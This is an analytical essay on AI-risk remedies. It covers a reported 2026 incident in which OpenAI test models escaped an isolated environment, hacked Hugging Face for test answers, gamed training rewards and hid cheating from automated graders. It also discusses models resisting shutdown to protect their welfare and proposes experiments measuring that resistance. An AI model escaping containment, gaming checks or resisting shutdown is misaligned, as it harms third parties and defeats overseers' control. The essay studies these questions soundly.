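The hardest objection to relational remedies is that they would not restrain a hostile AI system. Treadwell's kindness did not protect him from the bear. If a superintelligence seeks our resources, it won't matter that its developers paid their data workers well or asked disabled people about the design of a benefits system. A community can keep an AI system out of its town, but a laboratory elsewhere can still train a more dangerous one. Gebru has contrasted the "real harms" of AI with "imagined" existential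 risks, so DAIR's practices are unlikely to be well designed for preventing a takeover.

Defenders of relational remedies can reply that many such remedies work before a hostile system exists. If data workers, engineers and people who live near data centres could all refuse to take part, a superintelligence would be harder to build. But refusal only prevents a catastrophe if people can refuse nearly everywhere, so it faces the same problem of international coordination as MIRI's ban.

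Good relations among people can also make technical control work better. Suppose a contractor who rates a model's answers notices that the model behaves differently when it seems to detect that it is being checked. She is more likely to report this if the company treats her as a researcher and can't easily dismiss her. Technical monitoring depends on people like her at several points, and a company that overlooks them may never learn what they noticed.

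Another reply is that decent treatment might reduce an AI's reasons to fight, as supporters of legal rights for AI also argue. But an AI with nothing to gain from peace could exploit our trust. Carlsmith compares AIs to neighbours, and we can respect our neighbours while still locking our doors. People could likewise contain an AI and test it for deception while explaining their reasons to it and avoiding needless cruelty.

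None of these replies provides a way to stop a hostile superintelligence that has already escaped, but alignment research and shutdown switches would be no more useful by then. It is fairer to compare what each remedy can do before an escape. Technical control has one clear advantage there because it acts on the AI system directly, while relational remedies mostly act on the people around it. Relational remedies are therefore much easier to defend as an addition to technical control than as a replacement.

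### The dispute over cruelty to AI models

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that the ban covers only extreme cases. Users can still get frustrated, write dark fiction and do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake.

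Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026), he later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He thinks telling models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

Suleyman's warning could be right even if no AI system has ever felt anything. A model that has learned to speak and act as though its welfare matters might resist shutdown to protect that welfare, as well as to finish its task. This is a serious argument about the same danger that worries MIRI, and it fits the priority that Microsoft's draft code gives to human control.

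But the argument applies to what developers teach their models, whereas Anthropic's ban applies to what users do. A company could forbid cruelty without telling the model anything about its welfare, much as a museum forbids visitors to hit the statues. The two aren't fully separate, because developers train models on public writing and future models may learn about the ban from it. Still, the ban on its own inconveniences ordinary users very little, and it would prevent some suffering if Suleyman is wrong about consciousness.

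Plumwood would probably notice that a company has a convenient belief when it thinks the system it commands has no needs. That is a good reason to examine the belief carefully, but it doesn't show the belief is false. A company may find it just as convenient for customers to believe that its product is almost a person.

Anthropic also wants its models to accept control. It told Axios, for *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026), that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The practical disagreement is therefore over whether a model can learn that its welfare matters and still accept correction, and researchers could investigate this by experiment. They could give three copies of a model different training:

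| Copy | What it learns about its welfare |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | Its welfare matters |
| C | Its welfare matters, and this gives it no right to resist shutdown or retraining |

The researchers would then give each copy opportunities to avoid shutdown or retraining and count how often it took them. If B resisted more than A, that would support Suleyman's warning. If C resisted no more than A, developers might be able to avoid the problem by changing how they teach the idea. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each more capable generation of models and look for signs that a copy had recognised the test and was hiding its resistance.

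## How did one AI incident lead to different proposals?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nobody had told them to attack it. By the autumn, writers were citing the breach and similar incidents in arguments for better containment, stricter regulation, a ban on superintelligence and limits on the power of AI's owners. Comparing their accounts shows whether people who describe an event differently also recommend different remedies.

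### What happened

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by a system of AI agents that the company had not yet identified. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets, and reported the attack to the police.

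Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit security flaws. For this test, it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and left out some of the safeguards that its public products have, relying on an isolated environment to contain them. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

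In a technical report that August, OpenAI said that agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. This wasn't a full loss of control, because OpenAI's engineers could still shut the models down, but they didn't for eleven days because they hadn't noticed that the agents had reached the internet.

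OpenAI's July statement doesn't contain the word "rogue", but a Deutsche Welle news story attributed that description to the company the next day, under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, in Columbia Journalism Review, later advised journalists on how to cover AI without making it seem more human than it is.

### Were the models or the company to blame?

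Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, writes that people commonly read such incidents as showing either that AI companies are careless about security and testing or that their models are about to escape the companies' control. OpenAI's findings give some support to both readings.

OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during training, although nobody had programmed the models to steal answers. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and earned a reward for it, which reinforced this behavior. During the security test, some models also tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

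OpenAI's choices mattered too. The test contained 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so agents seem to have looked for help mostly when their task was very hard or impossible. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

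OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. An alert on 27 June led responders to more suspicious activity, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, and they shut it down. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios drew the same conclusion in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

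### Five accounts

Three other accounts come from outside the two companies. Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, published in *Noema*, that the breach is not evidence of rogue AI. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, treats it as a warning to take seriously. Alberto Garzón (2026), a former Spanish minister, blames AI's owners in *Have we lost control over AI?*. His essay is a looser match than the others because he doesn't name Hugging Face, but he discusses an engineer who activates a model that can attack companies and doesn't limit the damage it can do.

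| Account | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its models attacked another company during a test | The models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test | The models' actions were unintended | "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities" |
| Hugging Face | AI agents can carry out a whole attack | Weak points in its own systems; AI safeguards that also block defenders | The attacker followed no rules, while rules held the defenders back | "have a capable model you can run on your own infrastructure" |
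| Archer and Suhendra | People mistake a limit of AI for rebellion | Models cannot question the plan they are carrying out | Models cannot take responsibility for their plans | Learn "how we can actually control this risk" |
| Futrelle | AI agents keep escaping and hacking companies | Persistent agents without ethics, and companies that race to build stronger ones | Critics who dismiss the reports as marketing are wrong | "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively" |
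| Garzón | A few rich people control AI | Owners deploy it for profit | Whoever deploys a model without controls is responsible | "limit the power of those who control artificial intelligence" |

Hugging Face recommended a remedy before it knew who was responsible for the attack. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used an open model on their own computers instead, and advised others to have one ready. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, similarly called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", which is partly a distributive remedy. Delangue said he had long held this view, and his company's business depends on open models, so the identity of the culprit seems to have made little difference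 to his proposal.

It did affect Delangue's judgement of the culprit. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. In Stone's terms, the story had changed from intentional to inadvertent. That weakens the case for prosecution but not for liability, since a company can owe damages for harm it didn't intend.

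Archer and Suhendra think the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. The machine would have to be intelligent enough to handle almost any situation but unable to see when an order has become absurd. A person who kept failing at a task would eventually ask whether the task made sense. They argue that a language model can only continue a "plot" that someone else has started. The AI's handling of the unsolved tasks fits this description well, because a sensible employee would have reported that some of them might be impossible.

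But this doesn't refute MIRI's argument, which requires only that a system behave as though it has goals. Stockfish wins at chess without being able to consider whether chess is worth playing. A more reflective system might also question its orders and decide to pursue something worse. Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra, a student at Oxford, agree that AI is dangerous, so their dispute with MIRI is mainly about which kind of failure to expect. If they are right, it would help to train models to stop and report when a task can't be done, and to have a person review any plan that keeps failing. MIRI would presumably welcome both measures but consider them inadequate for a superintelligence.

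Garzón claims that an AI's "internal objectives are programmed in advance". OpenAI's evidence counts against this, since its models learned to cheat in ways nobody had planned. But his remedy doesn't depend on the claim, because he also says that whoever deploys a system without controls is responsible even for behaviour they didn't foresee, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. OpenAI did have controls, so on this view the question is whether they were good enough.

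Bode makes a similar argument about the breach itself in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*. He quotes a description of the models as pursuing their assigned objective further than their operators expected, and blames the people who set it up. He also thinks talk of rogue AI helps hide the company's conduct. In this case, though, the most damaging details about OpenAI's conduct came from an investigation it opened because its models had escaped.

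### Futrelle as a test case

*Controller Error*, an essay about a different incident, criticizes the rogue-agent framing with a testable claim: "if the story is rogue AI, the response is capability restrictions". If the story is about an unaccountable operator, the response is liability and similar rules. Futrelle doesn't fit this pattern. He describes agents "escaping their supposed human masters" and reports that some 1,200 of them coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, who said it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Yet he wants regulation, and complains that most of the measures Dario Amodei had proposed that September would be voluntary.

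"Regulate aggressively" could mean audits by many independent bodies or a licence from a single powerful agency, so it isn't clear how far Futrelle's remedy avoids concentrated authority. But his complaint about voluntary measures suggests that he wants legal duties for companies, which would be an institutional remedy.

It is also unclear how much of Futrelle's demand comes from the rogue-agent framing. He points out that criminals could direct a similar swarm of agents at the equipment that controls water filtration, and that there are good reasons to restrain the industry even if no takeover is coming. Someone could support aggressive regulation for those reasons alone. The article therefore shows that a writer can combine the framing with an institutional remedy, but not that the framing led him to it.

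Proposals from other people who accept the danger fit the pattern better. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were planning a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict new safety rules, and direct the government to seek treaties. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". A ban restricts what AI can do, as *Controller Error* predicts, but the bill's safety rules would also bind companies.

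Some sceptics think fear of AI may strengthen the case for controlling companies. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, denies that AI will exterminate humanity but suggests the idea may fuel the movement against big technology companies. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, thinks the industry profits from the hype but is glad it has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. These are political predictions, and the safety bill before Congress had stalled when Houser wrote. Still, they suggest that not everyone who dislikes the rogue-agent framing expects it to crowd out institutional remedies.

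### What OpenAI changed

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down its known work with the family of research models involved, and it found and stopped one more copy on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype that had done most of the damage, and of models derived from it.

In its August report, OpenAI plans to secure its research systems, monitor models' reasoning, improve alignment, and respond to incidents faster. High-risk work can no longer reach the internet directly or through another system, although some tasks may use a restricted service that supplies stored pages. When monitoring raises a serious alarm, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

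Two later pauses were separate from these measures. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). The eleven-day halt over a research model's internet access, from 20 September to 1 October, followed a later episode. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model must pass a review before staff can use it.

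Most of these measures are technical controls. The rules on incident response are partly institutional because they specify who may stop an experiment, but the August plan gives no one outside OpenAI that power. When an alert came on 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue. An outside body with the power to stop it might have done so, or might have made the same mistake.

### What the comparison can show

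In this small group, politics predicts the remedy better than the description of the AI. Futrelle and Garzón both write from the left and want to restrain AI companies, although one fears that AI is escaping control and the other says a minority has always controlled it. OpenAI, which didn't call its models rogue in July, proposed the most technical remedies. But OpenAI, like Microsoft with its code of conduct, chose measures it could take on its own. A magazine writer can demand a law but can't repair OpenAI's network.

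The writers also had different evidence. In July OpenAI was still investigating. Futrelle wrote in September, after the August report and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and drew on other incidents. He mentions attacks by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki and on RubyGems, a store of software code, and counts four companies that Anthropic's agents had hacked. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, quotes an earlier Anthropic disclosure that put the number at three. A writer who sees a series of escapes has more reason to demand a general law than one who is explaining a single failed test.

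OpenAI's two accounts make a better comparison, because the company's interests stayed much the same between July and August. In July it blamed models that were too focused on a narrow goal, and promised stronger containment, monitoring and alignment. In August it said its staff had also missed early signals, and it added a procedure for deciding who must respond to such signals and who may stop the work. However, OpenAI had learned new facts by then, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if people read different descriptions of the same facts.

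## Does the framing change which remedies people support?

The rival accounts of the Hugging Face breach came from writers with different politics and evidence, so comparing them doesn't show what effect the framing had. An experiment can isolate that effect by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of the same danger and comparing the remedies they choose. None of the AI experiments discussed here does exactly this, and the closest parallel comes from research on crime.

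### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the rest read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The crime figures, which made up most of the report, were identical. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools.

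The researchers had also asked 28 people how a city should deal with a literal beast or virus. People wanted to capture the beast and then cage or kill it, much as a laboratory might contain or shut down a rogue AI system. For the virus, they wanted to find the source and stop the spread.

Four further experiments, which recruited people online, changed how readers came across the word or what they had to do.

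| How readers met the word | What they did | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor repeated in the report | Proposed a solution | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | Proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Word shown before a report that didn't contain it | Proposed a solution | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence | Chose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
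| One word in the last sentence | Chose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

Merely thinking about beasts wasn't enough, since the word made no difference when readers saw it outside the report. Its early position in the report also seems to have mattered, because it could then affect how people read the rest. Hardly anyone noticed its influence. In the first experiment, 3% of students named the metaphor as the part that most influenced them, and most of the others pointed to the crime figures.

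What advisers choose to investigate matters for policy, because an adviser who looks only into police and prisons will mostly find evidence about them.

People in these experiments might have failed to think of social reform rather than rejected it. To check, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave readers a list of four or five policies and asked which were best. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42% of those who read "beast" put an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of those who read "virus". This gap was smaller than when people had to think of solutions themselves.

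Republicans were an exception. They favoured enforcement more than other people did, but reading "beast" didn't increase their support for it, perhaps because their views on crime were already settled.

Both papers measured a choice between remedies, which most of the research on AI does not.

### Researchers who found no effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with the same list of five policies. One had 253 people in the Netherlands, and the other three had 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and versions that left out phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could have reinforced either metaphor.

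The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. In the largest, 53% of people who read "beast" put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read "virus" and 56% of those who read "problem".

In two of the experiments, people ranked the policies before and after reading. Support for enforcement rose whichever version they read. On a scale from 0 to 2, it went from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Reading about a crime wave may make people want more police, however it is framed. Similarly, reading about any AI catastrophe might make people want drastic measures, and a researcher who tested only a rogue-agent text could mistake this for an effect of the framing.

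Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one policy (neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach). In an earlier survey, people rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). By 2014, a new group rated it 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform and combined data from the largest of the four experiments with data from their own new experiment, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement.

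This only weakly supports the original finding. Under the old classification, the same data suggested that "virus" made people *more* favourable to enforcement. Most of the difference also came from the disputed policy, which 20% of "beast" readers and 32% of "virus" readers chose. Support for longer prison sentences was about 6% in both groups. "Beast" readers were, if anything, more likely to choose welfare programmes and job creation, which are reforms.

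A simpler experiment in the 2015 paper is more convincing. It offered 521 people only two policies, more street patrols or better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of people who read the "beast" version and 53.4% of those who read the "virus" version. Party affiliation made a larger difference, with 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats choosing patrols.

In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) asked 115 people for their own proposals. "Beast" readers again leaned further towards enforcement, but the difference was statistically significant only on a test that looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. It was no longer significant once the researchers included the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally.

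These studies suggest that a metaphor can sometimes shift the choice of remedy by a few percentage points, but they don't show that it does so reliably. By the usual sample-size formula, a researcher would need about 1,750 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 34.0% against 29.6%. Steen and colleagues had about 350 per metaphor in their largest experiment, so they could easily have missed a gap that small. These experiments also mostly changed a single word, and a whole book about rogue AI might affect readers more.

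### Human-like words and an alarming text

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a related idea on AI itself. Critics often complain that writers make AI seem human. Hou and colleagues edited published articles about large language models and about systems that recommend films or products, producing human-like and neutral versions. In one article, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models think and make decisions, while the neutral version said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

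The study included 815 people in the United States. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages in one of the four versions, and 97 read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, which measured thirteen outcomes. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, and said whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI. They also answered questions about whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

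An ordinary significance test can't distinguish "the wording has no effect" from "we have too little data to tell". Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor for no effect = P(results, if there is no effect) / P(results, if there is an effect)

A Bayes factor of 5 means the results are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of no effect at about 83%. Researchers commonly treat values between one third and 3 as too weak to support either side. The Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers would expect if there were one, so Hou and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller and larger expected effects and got generally consistent results.

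In an analysis combining the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, including loss of control and all three measures of responsibility. It was inconclusive for the last outcome, about whether AI will match human teachers.

For language models alone, the results favoured no effect on only seven outcomes, and the result for loss of control was inconclusive. The evidence for no effect is therefore weakest for the technology that people worried about rogue AI mostly have in mind. The human-like wording was also mild. Saying that a model "thinks" is very different from saying that it will resist shutdown, so this study tests vocabulary more than the rogue-agent framing.

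The articles about danger had a clearer effect. After reading them, people had a worse view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). One article compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included these articles partly because earlier work by Palm and colleagues (2025) suggested that texts focused on risk can change how people see AI.

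The first result is firmer because people answered the same question about society before and after reading. They answered different questions about testing, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the change in questions.

The evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility readers of alarming articles assigned to developers (a Bayes factor of about 3.3 for no change). This gives little support to the idea that such articles shift blame from companies to machines, as critics of the rogue-agent framing might expect. However, some of the harms readers judged were minor, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, and people might assign blame differently after a catastrophe. The results for the AI system's own responsibility and for loss of control were inconclusive.

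Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI but did not ask anyone to choose a remedy. Someone who has lost confidence in safety testing might want better tests, a ban or a liability law. That loss of confidence may also be reasonable, since the articles gave reasons to worry. The articles differed from the other texts in content as well as wording, so their effect is closer to emphasis framing than to a change of vocabulary.

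### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

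This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but it is about what people worry about, not which remedies they support. People can worry about both dangers even when a government lacks the resources to tackle both.

### Research by campaigners

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would lead people to demand action on AI. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, and believe that AI could cause human extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw fifteen sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

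Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The method only compares messages with one another, so it can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. The study also didn't record whether anyone went on to sign a petition. The low ranking doesn't mean that few people care, since about 60% of people in polls cited in the study say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

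The study measured which message people find compelling but not which remedy they want. This leaves a gap in the authors' strategy of winning support for reducing AI's risks in general by talking about jobs and children. If a diagnosis guides the choice of remedy, people worried about jobs may ask for retraining or unemployment benefits, neither of which would restrain a superintelligence. In the authors' focus groups, people cared about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

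The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring support for remedies. Between July 2022 and March 2023, its researchers surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves. Some people read a short text about AI and others read nothing. Most of the texts concerned bias, and none presented AI as a rogue agent. One blamed large corporations that put profit above the public interest, and another described the people involved at every stage of building an AI system.

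The researchers asked how strongly people supported various policies. In the second wave, these included a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm, independent audits of training data, and a federal commission to regulate AI. But people rated each policy separately and could strongly support all of them. The published graphs show how the texts changed people's understanding of AI and bias, but not their support for the policies. For example, agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by roughly 4% to 6% when a text explained human involvement.

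The evidence on remedies comes from interviews. The FrameWorks Institute reports that interviewees who read texts emphasising the power behind AI thought of systemic solutions such as data transparency and stricter regulation of the industry. This is what critics of the rogue-agent framing would predict. However, the texts called for holding corporations accountable or giving people rights over their data, so the interviewees may have been repeating what they had just read.

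The institute also recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and isn't conscious. This definition seemed to reassure the participants who had said that AI could one day take over. It may help people think about biased data, but MIRI's argument doesn't require consciousness, so the definition gives them no good reason to stop worrying about a takeover.

### The missing experiment

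A better experiment would describe one catastrophe, give everyone the same estimate of the risk, and change only the cause. The catastrophe might be a permanent loss of people's say over how they live, with a stated risk of 5% in the next twenty years. Each participant would read one of four versions:

| Version | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Rogue agent | An AI system pursues its own goals and resists correction |
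| Race | Rival companies and governments hand over decisions to AI faster than anyone can check the results |
| Coup | A few leaders use obedient AI to seize power |
| No cause given | The text states only the outcome and the risk |

Participants would then have to divide an entire budget of 100 million dollars among five programmes, one for each kind of remedy.

| Kind of remedy | What the money would buy |
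|---|---|
| Technical control | Research on alignment, monitoring and shutdown |
| Concentrated authority | One national agency with the sole power to license advanced AI |
| Institutional | Independent auditors, and courts to hear claims against developers |
| Distributive | A public fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays dividends to every citizen |
| Relational | Paid panels of workers, patients and others affected by AI, with a right to refuse or renegotiate its use |

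A fixed budget matters because an alarming text could raise support for all five remedies. With a budget, a participant who wants to spend more on technical control must spend less on another remedy. If the critics are right, people who read about a rogue agent will spend more on technical control and concentrated authority, and less on the remaining three remedies, than the other groups. Researchers should report all five shares separately, in case spending rises on only one of the first two.

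If readers of the rogue-agent version spend more on technical control, they may be matching the remedy to the cause, which would be sensible. To test whether emphasis alone has an effect, the researchers need a second comparison in which everyone gets the same facts. Everyone would read that a rogue AI accounts for half the risk and a human coup for the other half. One version would put the rogue AI in the headline and describe it first and at greater length, while the other would do this for the coup. A difference in spending would then be hard to explain as sound reasoning from different information.

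Participants should write down their own proposals before they see the five programmes. Critics say the framing stops people from thinking of some remedies, and a list would remind them of those remedies. If the groups differ in what they propose but not in how they divide the money, showing people more options could be enough to solve the problem.

The crime studies suggest several precautions:

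- A separate group should rate how serious each text makes the danger seem. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky did this for their metaphors, "beast" scored 80 out of 100 and "virus" 78, but the supposedly neutral "problem" scored only 58.
- Another group should say what kind of remedy each programme is, at about the time of the main experiment, to avoid a repeat of the dispute over neighbourhood watch.
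- Each kind of remedy should have the same number of programmes. Three of the five policies in the disputed list originally counted as enforcement.
- The order of the programmes should vary, because people in the 2015 study were more likely to choose the first or last policy on the list.

Stating the same risk under each framing also doesn't guarantee that participants will believe it equally. Someone who finds rogue AI far-fetched may treat the stated 5% as almost zero. Participants should therefore estimate the risk themselves after dividing the money, so that the question can't influence how they divide it.

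The experiment would need to be fairly large. If the amount people give to technical control has a standard deviation of $20 million, the researchers would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $4 million between two versions. They would need nearly 1,600 per version to detect a difference of $2 million.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
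| Budgets differ when the causes differ, but not when only the emphasis does | People match the remedy to the cause |
| Budgets differ even when only the emphasis does | The framing favours some remedies without giving a reason |
| People's own proposals differ, but their budgets don't | The framing makes some remedies harder to think of |
| Neither proposals nor budgets differ | Any effect of a single reading is small |

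The researchers could invite participants back two weeks later to see whether any effect lasts. Even then, they would learn little about someone who has read about rogue AI every week for years. Hou and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study.

### Would officials respond in the same way?

None of these experiments studied the officials who write AI policy. Officials may be harder to influence than the public, because many already have firm views and they hear from lobbyists and specialists on several sides. Firm views may also explain why the crime metaphors had little effect on Republicans. But an official with twenty minutes to prepare for a meeting may rely heavily on a single briefing, and its framing could then matter a great deal.

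How officials respond to the framing may matter more than how the public does. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public ranks low, and they found in their own surveys that AI is one of those issues.

Researchers could run the same experiment with civil servants and legislative staff, but they would struggle to recruit many. With 100 officials per version, they could reliably detect only differences of about 8 million dollars or more. They could also ask each official to turn the text into a one-page briefing for a minister, and record which remedies it includes. Writing a briefing is closer to officials' ordinary work than dividing an imaginary budget, and it would show which options don't reach the minister.
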